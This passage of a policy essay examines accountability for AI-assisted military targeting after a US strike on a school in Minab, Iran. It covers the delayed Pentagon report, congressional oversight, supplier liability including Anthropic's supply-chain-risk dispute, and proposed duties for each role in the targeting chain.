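The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* notes that investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. By 27 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released the conclusions.

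This delay shows a weakness in one proposed remedy. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a clause in the House's 2027 defence bill that would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid, because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete and could postpone the 30-day deadline for as long as it calls the inquiry unfinished.

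On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, the House's human rights body, held a hearing on military AI that it had announced in June in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses said that human approval may not ensure control over decisions involving AI. They were right to separate approval from control, but the commission cannot pass legislation, so the hearing could only put the problem on record.

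A week later, Democratic lawmakers sent defence officials another letter. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports their concern that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. Letters from the minority party can attract attention, but officials can ignore them.

Congress can also remove a defence secretary. In November, Thomas Massie, a Republican, proposed eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, accusing him of dismantling the system for limiting civilian casualties. The House blocked the articles for the time being by voting 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. Hegseth dismissed the articles as "policy disagreements". Massie has since said he will not bring another resolution, according to CBS News'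 *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*, but Democrats are expected to revive the effort when they take control of the House.

Conviction would need two-thirds of the Senate, and the articles of impeachment mix Minab with unrelated disputes over Venezuela and drug-smuggling boats. A committee subpoena for the Minab report would be more narrowly focused, and the new majority will be able to issue one without the Senate's agreement.

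### What suppliers answer for

Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence. If its contract includes those terms, the Pentagon agreed to them and can ask for different ones next time. For example, it could plant outdated records in the data and require the software to catch a set share of them. That seems achievable now that Palantir has helped to build tools for finding outdated records.

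Victims have little chance of winning a lawsuit against a supplier in American courts. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that had helped to build the Vincennes's combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because it concerned combat. A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, gives suppliers a broader defence. A contractor is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that hides its detector's failures in snow could therefore lose the defence.

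Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons tests whether a supplier can insist on its own conditions. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, reports that Anthropic's federal contract ended on 27 February 2026. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the September ruling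 still stood in mid-November.

A supplier can still refuse to sell, but the ruling makes it riskier to sell with conditions attached. The government reasonably worries that a company might alter or withdraw a model during an operation. Anthropic's side of the argument is that a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The two conditions in dispute would probably not have prevented the strike on the school, since people approved it. A duty to disclose known error rates would be more relevant to target review, without giving the supplier power over operations.

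### The last person to click

Some critics fear that the person who approves a target will take the blame for a system that others designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gbele makes a similar argument about the Minab strike, which an early internal account reportedly attributed to human error in wartime. She objects that verification involves collection, analysis and classification, and that software may have influenced the earlier steps even if a person made the final mistake.

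The Cove describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. Neither has met the analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target. It would be unfair to hold the commander alone responsible for a fault in the model, and punishing the commander would not correct it.

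The record only partly supports the critics' fear. The military disciplined people directly involved in the strike after Kunduz, but after Belgrade the CIA punished those who had supplied the location, and after Kabul no one was officially punished. So far, mistakes involving many people have more often led to no individual punishment than to a scapegoat.

Others reply that command responsibility already solves the problem, because commanders choose whether to use the software, how many people review its output and how quickly. This argument is persuasive as a principle of military leadership but much weaker as criminal law, because command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and an honest mistake is not a crime.

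The principle can work without criminal law. After two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, the Navy relieved several commanders, including the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet. His superiors could remove him because they had lost confidence in his ability to command, without proving that he had caused either collision. A commander whose targeting cell was too small for its target list could lose the job on the same grounds.

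The Cove proposes more specific duties. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. A second person would have to approve riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask five questions. The first is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and the last is what the commander would ask if they had ten more seconds.

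The first question is the most valuable part of the proposal. Reading out the score is less useful, because a commander can repeat "point nine four" without knowing how often the model is right at that score. The Cove describes its procedures as examples for units to try and reports no tests of them.

The table applies the idea to the whole chain. The duties of the legal officer and the second approver follow The Cove. The other duties are inferences from the failures at Minab and from the tests and checks that a careful review needs.

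| Role | Duty | Evidence of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a database entry | Act on reported changes within a fixed time | A note about a new wall with no reply |
| Image analyst | Check dates and find an independent source | A log in which the analyst opened neither |
| Legal officer | Ask what supports the target apart from the AI | No question or answer on file |
| Second approver | Examine the evidence separately | An approval seconds after the first |
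| Commander | Supply enough people and time, and resolve warnings | Flagged sites approved without a reason |
| Programme manager | Test the software and its reviewers together | Fielding without a known miss rate |
| Supplier | Disclose known faults | A failure in internal tests that the customer never saw |

Written duties would make dereliction easier to prove, because a prosecutor would no longer have to argue about what "appropriate care" required of an analyst. They would also protect people who had fulfilled theirs. But people could each complete their own duties without noticing that the duties do not fit together, as happened in Kabul, so one commander still has to answer for the whole review.

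Analysts who expect a reprimand for every wrong label will be slower to report their mistakes, and their colleagues will not learn from those mistakes. Military aviation deals with this by running separate safety investigations, in which crews can speak under a promise of confidentiality and commanders may not use what they say to discipline them. Targeting staff could have the same protection when they report honest errors, and a separate disciplinary inquiry could deal with skipped checks and overridden warnings.
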